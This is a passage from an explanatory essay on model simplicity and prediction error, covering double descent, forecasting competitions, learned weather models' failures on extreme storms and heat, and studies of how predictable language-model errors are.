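| 90 | 10.0 | 5.1 |
| 98 | 89 | 45 |
| 110 | 10.8 | 5.5 |
| 200 | 1.71 | 1.11 |
| 500 | 1.03 | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Both errors peak near 100 features, where the model can just fit the 100 examples. If all features matter equally, the largest model predicts best. If ten features account for half the variance, a model with just those ten predicts much better than the largest one, even though error falls again after the peak. Double descent is a reason to avoid models that can just fit their training data, but it does not show that a very large model will predict better than a small one.

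Nakkiran and colleagues found double descent in much larger networks. They trained image networks of different widths on CIFAR-10, with wrong labels on 15% of the training pictures. The error on new pictures peaked for networks that were just large enough to fit the training data. It could also fall, rise and fall again as a single large network trained.

More training data sometimes made predictions worse. Translation networks of certain sizes did worse with 18,000 training sentences than with 4,000, because fitting the larger set required a larger network, which moved the peak in error to those sizes. The researchers predicted where the peak would occur from the largest number of examples that a training procedure could fit almost perfectly. Unlike a parameter count, this number also depends on the labels and the length of training.

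These experiments do not describe how most networks behave in practice. Wrong labels made the peak much more pronounced, and Nakkiran and colleagues report that it often disappeared when they stopped training at the best moment. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) write in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* that double descent generally does not appear when researchers measure how the accuracy of language models changes with size. Wilson adds that many language models don't have more parameters than training data, so their success conflicts less with the textbook view.

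### Why training favours simple functions

Wilson's explanation is that a model can be very flexible and still avoid overfitting if it prefers simple functions among those that fit the data. He illustrates this with a polynomial whose coefficients carry a penalty:

loss = misfit to the data + Σ γʲ × wⱼ²

Here wⱼ is the coefficient of the j-th power of x, and γ is a number greater than 1. If γ is 2, a coefficient on the fifteenth power adds 16,384 times as much to the penalty as an equally large coefficient on x itself. The polynomial therefore uses high powers only when they improve the fit enough to outweigh the penalty.

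He fitted a second-degree polynomial, an ordinary fifteenth-degree one and a fifteenth-degree one with this kind of penalty to data from three rules of varying complexity, using training sets of different sizes. Averaged over 100 fits, the penalised polynomial did at least as well as the others in every case. A 150th-degree version also fitted structured data sensibly, even though it could fit pure noise perfectly. A model that can memorise noise therefore won't necessarily predict badly when the data contain a real pattern.

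Engineers do not usually write such a penalty into a neural network, but a similar preference can arise because many more parameter settings produce simple functions than complex ones. As a toy example, suppose a curve has a bump only if ten switches are all on. Of the 1,024 possible settings, 1,023 produce a flat line. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) describes theory and experiments suggesting that, in real networks too, the chance that random parameters produce a particular function falls roughly exponentially as the function's description gets longer.

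Wilson cites an experiment in which researchers, instead of training networks the usual way, drew parameters at random until a network fit the training data. These networks predicted new cases about as well as conventionally trained ones. This is good evidence that the preference doesn't depend entirely on the training algorithm, but random search is far too slow for large networks.

Larger networks may prefer simple functions even more strongly. *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models* (2020) measures how many parameters the data actually determine:

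effective dimensionality = Σ λ/(λ + α)

Each λ measures how sharply the fit worsens when the parameters change in one direction, and α is a constant. If α is 1, a direction with λ = 10 adds 0.91 to the total and one with λ = 0.01 adds only 0.01. Among networks that fitted their training data almost perfectly, those with a lower total generally predicted better.

*Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) found a similar pattern with a different measure. As networks grew beyond the interpolation threshold, the effective number of parameters they used on training images kept rising, but the number they used on new images fell. *Classical Statistical (In-Sample) Intuitions Don't Generalize Well* (2024) traces part of the conflict with the textbooks to this distinction between training inputs and new ones. The formulas behind Akaike's criterion concern error on new measurements taken at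 the same points as the training data. At those points, all curves that fit noisy data perfectly have the same expected error, because they all reproduce the noise. Their errors can differ only at new points, and most of the inputs a network receives in use are new.

Wilson also gives a mathematical guarantee based on compression. If C is the size of the compressed network in bits, n the number of independent training examples and δ the accepted chance that the guarantee fails, then

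share of errors on new cases ≤ share on training cases + √((C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(1/δ))/(2n))

With 50,000 training examples and 95% confidence, a network that compresses to 1,000 bytes will have an error rate on new cases at most 24 percentage points higher than in training. If the network were instead stored as 1,558,026 parameters at 32 bits each, the limit would be more than 1,800 percentage points, which is useless. The number of parameters does not appear in the formula, so a huge network can still have a useful guarantee if it compresses well. Wilson reports that researchers have used this kind of result to show that a network with millions of parameters misclassifies at most 16.6% of CIFAR-10 pictures, again with 95% confidence. The guarantee holds only if new cases come from the same source as the training data, so it doesn't cover distribution shift.

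### What remains disputed

Wilson concludes that explaining these phenomena never required a new theory of how models generalise, because the necessary mathematics had existed for decades. The researchers who ran the random-label experiment still argued in 2021 that a new theory was needed. Wilson himself considers it an open question why larger networks seem to have a stronger bias towards simple functions.

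Researchers also disagree about where the preference for simple functions comes from. Belkin and colleagues credit much of it to training procedures that favour small coefficients, while Wilson thinks the training algorithm probably plays no major role. Some explain good predictions by the large share of parameter space that good solutions occupy. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* argues that this large share is a consequence of the preference, not a rival explanation.

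*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) raises a more basic objection. Classical theory proves that simplicity leads to good predictions, but it measures the simplicity of a whole class of models. The newer explanations concern the simplicity of individual models, for which the paper finds no comparable proof. Wilson's compression guarantee does apply to individual models, but it doesn't fully meet the objection. It would hold for any coding scheme fixed in advance, including one that gave short codes to functions most people would call complicated. The guarantee is therefore stronger when the analyst guesses well which functions to expect, and whether simple functions are a good guess depends on the problem.

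Some evidence suggests that it does depend on the problem. The same paper cites research suggesting that the usual neural networks are nearly ideal for classifying images but less suitable for data in tables. This fits Norton's view that simplicity stands in for facts about a particular case.

Larger networks do not always predict better, even beyond the threshold. *Investigating the Impact of Model Width and Density on Generalization* found that if enough training labels are wrong relative to the number of examples, error starts to rise again in very wide networks, and networks of intermediate width do best. Some of the old advice to limit a model's size therefore still applies when the data are poor.

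### Simple functions that nobody can follow

In *Parsimony*, the philosopher Elliott Sober is unsurprised that people find simple theories easy to understand and use. He is puzzled about why simplicity should be a sign that a theory is true or predicts accurately. Statistical arguments address the question of truth and accuracy, but the argument for keeping models simple also relies on people being able to follow them.

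A straight line is both smooth and easy to check by hand, but a larger model can have the first advantage without the second. Belkin and colleagues fitted two curves exactly to the same ten points, one with 40 random features and the other with 4,000. The larger model was simpler by their measure, which is based on the size of the coefficients. It scored 159, compared with 695 for the smaller model, and its curve looked smoother. But checking one of its predictions by hand would mean adding up 4,000 terms instead of 40.

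A model can also be easy to follow without being simple in the statistical sense. The rule that keeps the larger of two measurements and replaces the other with zero has thousands of effective degrees of freedom, but anyone can apply it. The quartic through the five points overfits badly, but a person can trace its wrong prediction at x = 6 to the errors in the five measurements by hand.

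## Simple and complex methods in forecasting and everyday judgement

Forecasting is a fair test of the argument for simplicity, because forecasters make their predictions before they know the outcome and anyone can measure the errors afterwards. The results differ by field. For decades, simple methods did well at forecasting business and economic figures, but neural networks now often predict the weather better than models built from physical equations.

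### Green and Armstrong's review

*Simple versus complex forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2015) found 97 comparisons of simple and complex methods in 32 papers. In 81 of them, the simple method was more accurate than the complex one or about as accurate. In the 25 papers that gave figures, complex methods had on average 27% more error than simple ones.

They call a method simple if the people who use its forecasts can understand it, including how the parts of the model relate to each other and how the forecast relates to a decision. The definition doesn't depend on the number of variables. One of their simple models, for US presidential elections, has 27 variables with equal weights. Its error was 29% lower than that of the most accurate of the nine regression models from which the variables were taken. Users can understand the model because it only adds up the variables, and it largely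 avoids overfitting because nobody has to estimate the weights.

SAS's *Model interpretability in forecasting* describes a similar case, in which a data scientist at an eyewear company wanted a demand model that staff could understand, so he or she replaced an abstract statistical model with one that had more variables. The new model predicted about as well as the old one. Green and Armstrong's review therefore supports methods that people can follow, even if they have many parts.

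Several features of the review may have favoured simple methods. Green and Armstrong judged for themselves which methods were simple. They asked other forecasters for evidence against their conclusion, but added few of the suggested studies because most equated complexity with the number of variables. Two researchers disputed their analysis of a study of neural networks. Some of the comparisons came from a special journal issue on simplicity that Green and Armstrong introduced. They call their assessments crude and do not claim that their search was comprehensive. *Is there a golden rule?* (2015), a commentary on a companion paper, objects more broadly that no method of extrapolation suits every forecasting problem.

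The 27% figure also obscures how well the best complex methods did, because Green and Armstrong often compared simple methods with the average result of several complex ones. Later forecasting competitions showed that a complex method can win even when most complex methods do badly.

### The M competitions

Much of the best evidence comes from the M competitions, named after the forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis. The organisers give entrants the early part of many data series, such as monthly sales, and score their forecasts of the rest. Green and Armstrong calculated that the simplest suitable methods had 34% less error than the more complex ones in the first competition, published in 1982. The advantage fell to 27% in the second and almost 1% in the third, published in 2000.

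Green and Armstrong suggest that entrants had learned which simple methods were hard to beat and had built on them. The result of the third competition also depends on their broad definition of simplicity. One of the three methods they counted as simple was Rule-Based Forecasting, an expert system that Armstrong helped design and that began with 99 rules.

Complex methods won the next two competitions. The fourth, in 2018, used 100,000 time series. Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos reported that the winner combined a neural network with exponential smoothing, a running average that gives recent values more weight. Its error was nearly 10% lower than a plain average of three smoothing methods produced. However, all six entrants that used machine learning alone did worse than the plain average.

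In the fifth competition, in 2020, teams forecast sales at Walmart stores. Most of the leading teams used machine learning based on decision trees, and the winner's error was about 22% below that of the best standard benchmark, a version of exponential smoothing. Yet only 7.5% of the 5,507 teams beat the benchmark. A company that picked a team at random would have done better with smoothing, but a company that could test many teams on past data had good reason to prefer a complex method. In the sixth competition, on financial markets, most teams did not beat a forecast that gave every outcome the same probability.

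The amount of related data probably explains much of this variation. Store sales are affected by the same holidays, prices and weekly patterns, so one model can learn from thousands of series, which keeps its variance low. Researchers have since trained large networks on series from many fields and applied them to new series without further training. Ansari and colleagues reported in 2024 that Amazon's Chronos, a family of such models, predicted unfamiliar data about as well as models trained on those data, and occasionally better.

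### Weather forecasts in 2026

The two leading kinds of weather forecasting model are both complex. A physics-based model calculates how air, heat and moisture move through the atmosphere. A learned model is a neural network trained on about 40 years of reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. The network uses the current state of the atmosphere to predict its state some hours later, then repeats the step. Forecasters can therefore compare a complex model built from equations that scientists wrote with one that learned its rules from data.

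The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs both physics-based and learned models. Its learned ensemble, a set of 51 slightly different forecasts, went into operation in July 2025, and ECMWF (2025) reported gains of up to 20% over physics-based models on measures that included surface temperature. ECMWF's *AIFS ENS becomes operational* compares the learned and physics-based ensembles against weather station observations. The learned ensemble predicted temperature better at every range and rainfall better in the first half of the forecast, but the physics-based ensemble predicted wind better. ECMWF upgraded both systems together in May 2026. Most learned models still need the physics-based system to estimate the starting weather conditions.

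Hurricane forecasters have seen some of the largest gains. Lowry (2026) reports in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* that Google DeepMind's model had predicted hurricane tracks more accurately so far in 2026 than any other publicly available guidance, including the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts. In October, the model predicted from the start that Hurricane Isaias would hit the western Florida Panhandle, while conventional models pointed towards Louisiana, according to *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026). Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) says the model gives up to an extra day of warning.

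*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) compared the learned model FGN with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on 41 tropical cyclones from 2025. FGN predicted the storm's position better in about 90% of cases, but its peak winds were too weak, and the ensemble predicted those more accurately. The reanalysis that supplied most of FGN's training data also understates cyclone winds, so the error probably came at least partly from the data.

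Nobody fully understands why learned weather models are so accurate. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes that leaving out fine detail helps them. In a physics-based model, small, fast air motions make errors grow quickly. A network trained only on coarse snapshots of the atmosphere can learn how those motions usually affect larger ones without reproducing the rapid error growth.

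Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested this with four versions of the learned model Pangu-Weather. The version that forecasts a day at a time gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days, while the hourly version did so for only 2.0 days. The hourly version has to run 24 times as often, so its errors have more chances to accumulate. But in a simplified mathematical system, short steps alone mostly did not produce the physics-like error growth. That growth appeared when the networks also learned from the small-scale variables. If the explanation is right, leaving out detail helps even very large models, although it doesn't make them easier for people to follow.

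ECMWF's first operational learned model also produced an error that its developers traced. It began to predict blobs of rain, which they called "rain pox", far from any real weather system. ECMWF (2026) explains that an update to the physics-based system had changed the soil moisture values in the network's starting data, and that the network had learned an unphysical link from soil moisture to rain. The developers corrected the starting data and retrained the network with less weight on soil moisture. This fixed the rain pox, and the scores improved slightly. The developers did not need to fully understand the network to fix the error, but they noticed it only after the model had gone into use.

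### Storms stronger than any in the training data

A network that forecasts ordinary weather well may do poorly on kinds of events absent from its training data. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* They trained FourCastNet, an early learned weather model, without any samples in which air pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. This excluded almost all cyclones of Category 3 and above, and a quarter of the data. As a control, they trained other copies on a data set of the same size that kept the strong storms.

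The researchers then ran the networks on 20 Category 5 cyclones. The networks trained on strong storms predicted the intensification fairly well. Those trained without any predicted that the pressure would fall to about 980 hectopascals and hardly further, whereas in the real storms it fell below 970. When started from a storm that was already very strong, these networks predicted that it would weaken. Someone relying on them would have prepared for a moderate hurricane, with no sign in the output that the forecast was wrong.

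The weakness did not show up in the usual scores. Networks trained without strong storms did about as well as those trained with them on global weather, weaker cyclones and the tracks of the Category 5 storms. They did worse only at forecasting the intensity of the Category 5 storms.

In a further test, Sun and colleagues removed strong storms in only one ocean basin from the training data. Networks trained without strong western Pacific cyclones could still predict some of them, apparently because they had learned from storms elsewhere. Deep low-pressure systems outside the tropics did not help, although their pressures were just as low, because different physical processes drive them. The training data had to contain events that worked in the same way, and pressure readings alone could not show whether it did.

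The experiment covers one older network and one kind of event. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports a similar weakness in Pangu-Weather, which predicted typhoon tracks better than physics-based models overall but did worse on rare storms that suddenly changed direction.

### Record-breaking heat, cold and wind

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) tested three leading learned models on many more events. A temperature counted as a heat record if it was higher than any in the reanalysis for that place and month from 1979 to 2017. This gave 162,751 heat records for 2020, counting each place and time separately, and tens of thousands of cold and wind records.

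The learned models mostly beat HRES, ECMWF's single high-resolution physics-based forecast, across all weather, but HRES was more accurate on record-breaking weather at almost every lead time. The learned models predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme they would be, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the record was broken. Zhang, in the University of Geneva's *AI falls short in predicting weather extremes*, compares this to an implicit ceiling at the most extreme values in the training data.

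*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) disputes this interpretation. Developers train networks like these to minimise squared error, which they do best by predicting the average of the possible outcomes, and that average is milder than the worst of them. HRES instead calculates one possible course of the weather, including any extremes.

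Suppose, for example, that actual temperatures and those predicted by a physics-based run are both normally distributed around the usual temperature, with a standard deviation of 5 °C, and that their correlation is 0.8. Multiplying the run's predicted departure from the usual temperature by 0.8 then gives the smallest average squared error.

| | Physics-based run | Run multiplied by 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
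| Typical error over all days (°C) | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| Typical error when the truth is 15 °C above normal | 4.2 | 5.9 |
| Average shortfall when the truth is 15 °C above normal | 3.0 | 5.4 |
| Average shortfall when the truth is 20 °C above normal | 4.0 | 7.2 |

The milder forecast is more accurate than the run overall but less accurate on extremes, and it falls further short as the extreme grows. Zhang and colleagues found this same pattern. Because the milder forecast contains exactly the same information as the run, the pattern alone cannot show that a network is unable to extrapolate.

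Another of Zhang and colleagues' results is harder to explain this way. They shifted each model's forecasts up and down to test how well it warned of records at different levels of caution. This should undo much of the mildness, but HRES still gave better warnings. Wessel and colleagues, however, cite studies in which adjusted forecasts from such networks contained more information about extremes than physics-based forecasts did.

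They propose to avoid the problem by comparing ensembles, which give probabilities. Using land temperatures from 2022, they compared two learned ensembles with ECMWF's physics-based one. Three days ahead, the learned ensembles scored 21% and 24% better at predicting whether a heat record would occur. Between 39% and 45% of the records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9% to 21% for the learned ones.

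A simple method also did well on that last measure. Wessel and colleagues corrected the physics-based ensemble with a formula that has six parameters for each place and forecast range, and the share of records hotter than every forecast fell to between 9% and 16%. But the corrected ensemble predicted records too often, and the learned ensembles still had better overall scores for extremes.

The result depends on which dataset researchers treat as the true weather. The reanalysis contained 622,799 heat records for 2022 and ECMWF's operational analysis contained 795,818, but only 317,268 appeared in both. The learned ensembles clearly beat the physics-based models when scored against the operational analysis, on which their developers had fine-tuned them. Results were mixed when scored against the reanalysis. The learned ensembles also did better when scored against measurements from 5,778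 weather stations, but by smaller margins. This is good evidence that learned models can now predict record heat at least as well as physics-based ones, though it comes from one year and one kind of event.

Wessel and colleagues' results are compatible with Sun and colleagues' finding. A temperature that sets a May record for one town can still resemble those in many heatwaves in the training data, whereas Sun and colleagues removed strong tropical storms worldwide from their training data. Wessel and colleagues say that their results do not rule out limits on extrapolation.

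### Whether anyone could have foreseen the failures

Forecasters could have predicted some of these failures from how the networks were trained, without following their calculations. Anyone who knew that the training data contained no strong cyclones had reason to doubt predictions about them. Anyone who knew that a network had been trained to minimise squared error could also have expected its extremes to be too mild.

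Such knowledge is an unreliable guide to how far a failure extends. Sun and colleagues were surprised that their networks could apply anything learned from one ocean to another. Zhang and colleagues expected that learned ensembles would probably have similar difficulties with records, because they learn from the same data. But the learned ensembles that Wessel and colleagues tested did better on record heat than the physics-based one. Rain pox was even harder to foresee. A developer could have found it by varying the soil moisture input, but would first have had to suspect soil moisture among the many inputs, much as testers of the skin cancer network would have had to suspect skin tone.

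### Grand theories and detailed plans

People also forecast without writing a model down. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected predictions about politics and economics from 284 experts over roughly two decades. Experts who explained events through one overarching theory did substantially worse on average than those who drew on many smaller observations. He called the first group hedgehogs and the second foxes, terms he borrowed from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin.

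Tetlock's finding that foxes did better than experts with one big theory counts against simplicity in judgement, because one big theory is in some ways the simplest model an expert can have. But foxes don't necessarily have a more complex theory. They may do better because their separate considerations partly offset each other's errors, as happens when several forecasts are averaged, and Green and Armstrong count averaging as a simple method. Tetlock also found no field in which experts clearly beat crude rules that extended past trends.

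Detailed planning can make people's predictions about their own affairs less accurate. In 2002 Buehler, Griffin and Ross asked one group of people to describe where, when and how they would do their Christmas shopping. On average, this group expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while a group asked only when they would finish expected to do so four days before. Both groups finished about three days before.

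A plan usually lists the steps a person intends to take but not what might interrupt them. If each of ten steps has a 95% chance of going to schedule and delays are independent, the chance that all ten do is only about 60%. Adding detail therefore doesn't remove the bias towards optimism and may make the plan feel more certain. In related research, students expected to finish assignments ten days before the deadline but finished one day before. When the researchers asked about similar past work, the students correctly said they usually finished one day before the deadline.

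Psychologists call a forecast based on similar past cases the outside view, and one based on the details of the case at hand the inside view. The students had the information for an accurate outside view but did not use it.

### Causal models for new situations

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky accepts these findings but argues that people apply them too widely. He thinks the outside view works best when cases have similar causes and people tend to be too optimistic about them, as with Christmas shopping. In a new situation, there may be no similar cases, or people may disagree about which cases are similar. They then need a detailed model of causes to tell which similarities matter. For example, the engineers planning the first Moon flight had no earlier ones to average, but they could calculate the trajectory.

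Yudkowsky describes the founder of a small company who expected it to grow no larger than the average firm in a related industry. He replied that the founder's customers would use the product very differently from that industry's customers, so the average might not apply. He wanted the founder to work out who would benefit from the product and what was limiting growth. He says this was not a call for more confidence, since such a causal model can also show that a plan will fail.

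A person with a detailed theory can explain away any result. Yudkowsky's remedy is to predict the result before seeing it and to give up the theory if the prediction fails. When colleagues ran experiments to test ideas about AI, he asked to see the code first so that he could record his own predictions. This guards against explanations like Starbuck's for his miscalculated correlations. Starbuck devised them after seeing the numbers, when almost any pattern can seem reasonable.

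Yudkowsky's evidence is thin. He relies mainly on three conversations, which he calls an unfair and biased illustration, and does not count how often detailed models succeeded. He also concedes that people who can't easily give up a failed theory might do better without one, and that explaining a puzzling market well takes skills that many founders lack.

Weather forecasting gives his argument mixed support. Physics-based models meet his condition unusually well, because they are detailed causal models that their builders test against new weather every day. In Wessel and colleagues' test, they still predicted record heat less well than learned ensembles did, perhaps because most of the records were new only locally. The storms in Sun and colleagues' experiment were a better example of a novel situation, and the networks failed on them, but the experiment did not include a physics-based model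 for comparison.

Prediction is also most useful where results come quickly and a wrong prediction does little harm. A founder can guess how customers will react to a prototype, watch them use it the next day and revise the theory. Forecasters may have no chance to test their predictions about an unprecedented hurricane before it hits.

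## Whether people can predict where a language model will fail

Forecasters could guess some of the failures of learned weather models because they knew which storms the training data lacked. A language model's training data cover so many subjects that a list of gaps would be little help. Researchers have therefore mostly studied behaviour, by giving models many questions, recording the mistakes and looking for patterns that would let people predict new ones.

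### Errors on questions that people find easy

People usually expect someone who can do hard sums to manage easy ones. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (*Nature*, 2024), Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues tested whether that expectation holds for language models. They compared models of different sizes from each of three families: OpenAI's GPT, Meta's LLaMA, and BLOOM, which an international group of researchers built. Some of the models had received extra training to follow instructions. The most capable was GPT-4.

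The models added numbers, solved anagrams, answered questions about geography and science, and rearranged information into a new format. The researchers measured the difficulty of each task, for example by the number of carried digits in a sum or letters in an anagram. They also asked people to predict how hard the questions would be, and had people judge whether the models' answers were right.

Human expectations were a fair guide to the models' average performance, since questions that people found easy were also easier for the models. But even the largest models with the most instruction training had no range of easy questions where they made no mistakes or where people reliably noticed the mistakes. Suppose a model gets 97% of easy questions right and 50% of hard ones. A person who knows this can predict more errors on hard questions, but about 30 in every thousand easy answers will still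 be wrong, and difficulty will not help the person decide which of those thousand to check.

Early models often avoided a question, whereas later ones much more often gave a wrong answer that looked sensible. In an invented example, an early model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly, avoids 40 and gets 10 wrong, while its successor answers 75 correctly, avoids 5 and gets 20 wrong. The successor is more accurate but gives twice as many answers that could mislead someone. The paper's title calls the later models less reliable in this sense, not because they knew less.

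These results describe models that companies have long since replaced. Ethan Mollick, who writes about using AI at work, tried Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 before its release in November. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) still finds the model "jagged", meaning as good as an expert at much of a task but well behind people at other parts. He says the gaps are "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations", which makes them harder to describe. This is one user's impression, but if he is right, easy questions now cause fewer errors and people have lost a rough rule for predicting where errors will occur.

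### Predicting success from what a question demands

A single scale of difficulty is crude because a question can be hard in several ways. A question about an obscure river needs knowledge and hardly any reasoning, while a logic puzzle may need the reverse. Some of the same researchers have since replaced the single scale with 18, each for a different demand that a question can make, including several kinds of knowledge and reasoning. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025, published in *Nature* in 2026), Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues wrote a scoring guide for each scale. A language model applies the guides, so nobody has to rate the questions by hand. The researchers used the guides on 63 tasks and tested 15 language models.

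The ratings describe the question and not how current models perform on it, so the scales do not run out as models improve. Once a language model has answered many rated questions, researchers can draw up its ability profile. Its ability on one scale is roughly the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. A simplified formula for a single demand would be

chance of success = 1/(1 + e^(demand − ability))

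A model with an ability of 3 would then have an 88% chance on a question rated 1, a 50% chance on one rated 3 and a 12% chance on one rated 5. With several demands, the profile can separate questions that would have the same overall difficulty score. A model with an ability of 4 for knowledge and 2 for reasoning will probably do well on a question rated 3 for knowledge and 1 for reasoning, but badly on one rated 1 for knowledge and 3 for reasoning, although the total is the same.

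Zhou and colleagues trained a predictor on the demand ratings and each model's record of right and wrong answers. They compared it with two kinds of predictor that did not use the ratings. One used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and the other was a language model further trained to predict success. The predictor that used the ratings did better on individual questions, and its advantage was largest on tasks and benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) that it had not seen before.

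That is encouraging for anyone who hopes to predict failures without knowing how a network works inside. Most of the failures in earlier sections that people did not foresee happened under distribution shift, where this method had its greatest advantage. But the method could beat other predictors on unfamiliar questions and still be wrong fairly often, and those questions still came from benchmarks, whose answers someone can mark. The method also needs a record of each new model's answers before it can predict anything about that model.

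The value of such a predictor depends on how well it separates correct answers from wrong ones. Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly. A predictor that gives every question a 90% chance of a correct answer is right on average but doesn't help anyone decide which answers to check. A better one might give 800 questions a 98% chance and the other 200 a 58% chance. If both figures are accurate, the first group contains 16 errors and the second 84, so a person who checks only the second group, a fifth of the answers, will see 84% of the errors. They will not know beforehand what those errors will be, and they will miss the 16 in the first group.

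The demand ratings can also help explain failures, to a limited extent. A model may fail a reasoning test made up of chemistry problems because it lacks knowledge of chemistry. The ratings show researchers that the test measures both reasoning and chemistry knowledge, so they can look for questions that need only reasoning. Such an explanation identifies the model's weaknesses, as a teacher might for a pupil, but it doesn't show what the network did on a particular question.

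### Consistent and scattered errors

If a model fails 20% of questions of some kind, it might fail the same fifth of them every time, or it might fail any of them one time in five. In the first case, a person who has found an error can expect it again. In the second, they can't predict which attempts will fail, although asking a question again may expose an error.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured which kind predominates. They split a model's error into squared bias and variance, as with the driver's estimates of the journey time. The driver's variance came from using different weeks of data. Here the trained model stays the same, and the variance comes from repeated attempts at the same question. They then calculated

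error-incoherence = variance / (squared bias + variance)

A score of 0% means the model makes the same errors on every attempt. A score of 100% means its errors vary between attempts, with no consistent error.

The calculation is easiest to follow for programming tasks, where a model repairs software and automatic tests either pass or fail. Suppose two models are each given ten tests and both pass 80% of them on average.

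| Model | Squared bias | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails the same two tests in every run | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 | 0% |
| Fails each of the ten tests in a fifth of runs | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 80% |

An ordinary benchmark score would not distinguish these models. A programmer could use the first safely by doing two jobs themselves, but would have to check everything the second produced.

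The researchers tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, all of which write out their reasoning before they answer. The tasks were graduate-level science questions (GPQA), general knowledge questions (MMLU), 500 software repairs (SWE-bench Verified) and questions about how a model would behave in situations that matter for safety, such as a proposal to change its goals.

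The researchers collected at least 30 attempts at each question. For the science and general knowledge questions, they used ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt, with three attempts for each set. Part of the variance comes from these changes in the prompt, which is realistic because users phrase things differently. The models mostly gave a probability for each possible answer, so they could express doubt and did not have to pick one option at random. The main results for these questions use a logarithmic measure of error instead of the squared one, but the trends looked similar with either.

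### Errors after long reasoning

The clearest result is that error-incoherence was higher on questions that models reasoned about for longer. The researchers sorted the questions by average length of reasoning and divided them into equal groups, and error-incoherence rose with length for all the models and tasks they measured. In the software repairs, it rose with the number of actions a model took. When Sonnet 4 answered an open-ended question about being disconnected, it responded differently on nearly every attempt.

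The open-ended answers are weaker evidence than the rest. The questions had no correct answer, so the researchers converted each response to an embedding and measured how widely the embeddings spread. Two responses that express the same view in different words can have different embeddings, so some of the spread may come from wording alone.

Models reason longer about harder questions, so the result might be due to the difficulty of the questions rather than the length of the reasoning. Hägele and colleagues therefore also compared attempts at the same question, dividing them into those with more reasoning than the median for that question and those with less. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their error-incoherence was substantially higher. The researchers found the same pattern in the software repairs when they split the runs by number of actions.

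This rules out the simplest version of the objection, since both groups faced the same question. It does not show that long reasoning causes scattered errors, since a model may write more because its attempt has already gone wrong. The software runs also had a limit of one hour and 250 messages, and a run that reached the limit counted as having changed nothing. Some long runs may have failed because of the limit, which would add to the scatter among them.

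One of the paper's experiments suggests that longer reasoning does not in itself raise error-incoherence. When the researchers used the models' settings to allow more reasoning, accuracy improved, and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. If length were the cause, error-incoherence should have risen. The researchers suspect that a larger allowance gives a model more opportunity to go back and correct itself, though companies have not published how these settings work.

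Unusual length can be a useful sign for someone trying to foresee errors, even if it doesn't cause them. Anyone can count the words or actions in an attempt without understanding them. An attempt that runs much longer than others at the same question is worth repeating. Based on these results, it is no more likely to be wrong, but if it is wrong, another attempt is more likely to disagree with it.

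### Larger models and the hardest questions

If the old argument is right, errors become harder to foresee as a model grows. The Qwen3 models allow a fairly direct test because they share a design and differ mainly in size, up to 32 billion parameters. Researchers grouped 5,700 general knowledge questions by difficulty, measured by how long the largest model reasoned about them. Larger models were more accurate in every group, and accuracy rose fastest with size on the hardest questions.

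On easy questions, larger models made more consistent errors than smaller ones. On the hardest group of questions, their errors were about as scattered as those of smaller models or more so, though Hägele and colleagues call this trend noisy. Reasoning length predicted scattered errors better than model size did.

Errors in the answer key may partly explain the result for easy questions. The calculation assumes that every official answer is correct. If 10 in 1,000 are wrong, a perfect model will be marked wrong on only those 10 questions every time, and its error-incoherence will be 0%. As models approach perfect accuracy, their remaining errors will look increasingly consistent, whatever is happening inside them.

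Size had its strongest effect in an artificial task. The researchers trained small networks to imitate a program that moves towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. They gave the networks 20,000 recorded routes, each of 4,096 short steps, and then had each network produce its own route. As the networks grew, the bias in where they ended up shrank much faster than the variance, which means they learned where to go sooner than they learned to keep to the route.

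It is uncertain how much this applies to language models that do practical work. The networks learned by predicting the next step on a correct route, so they had little practice at recovering from their own mistakes. Developers also train modern models on whether a whole task succeeds, which rewards recovery. In a survey, people judged more intelligent animals, humans, organisations and AI models to be less coherent, but this measured only their opinions.

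### What the ratio hides

Error-incoherence can rise when a model improves. For example, one model might have a squared bias of 0.16 and a variance of 0.04, and a better model a squared bias of 0.01 and a variance of 0.03. The last column gives the error if a user averages ten independent attempts, which divides the variance by ten but does not change the bias.

| Model | Squared bias | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence | Error after averaging ten attempts |
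|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 20% | 0.164 |
| Better | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 75% | 0.013 |

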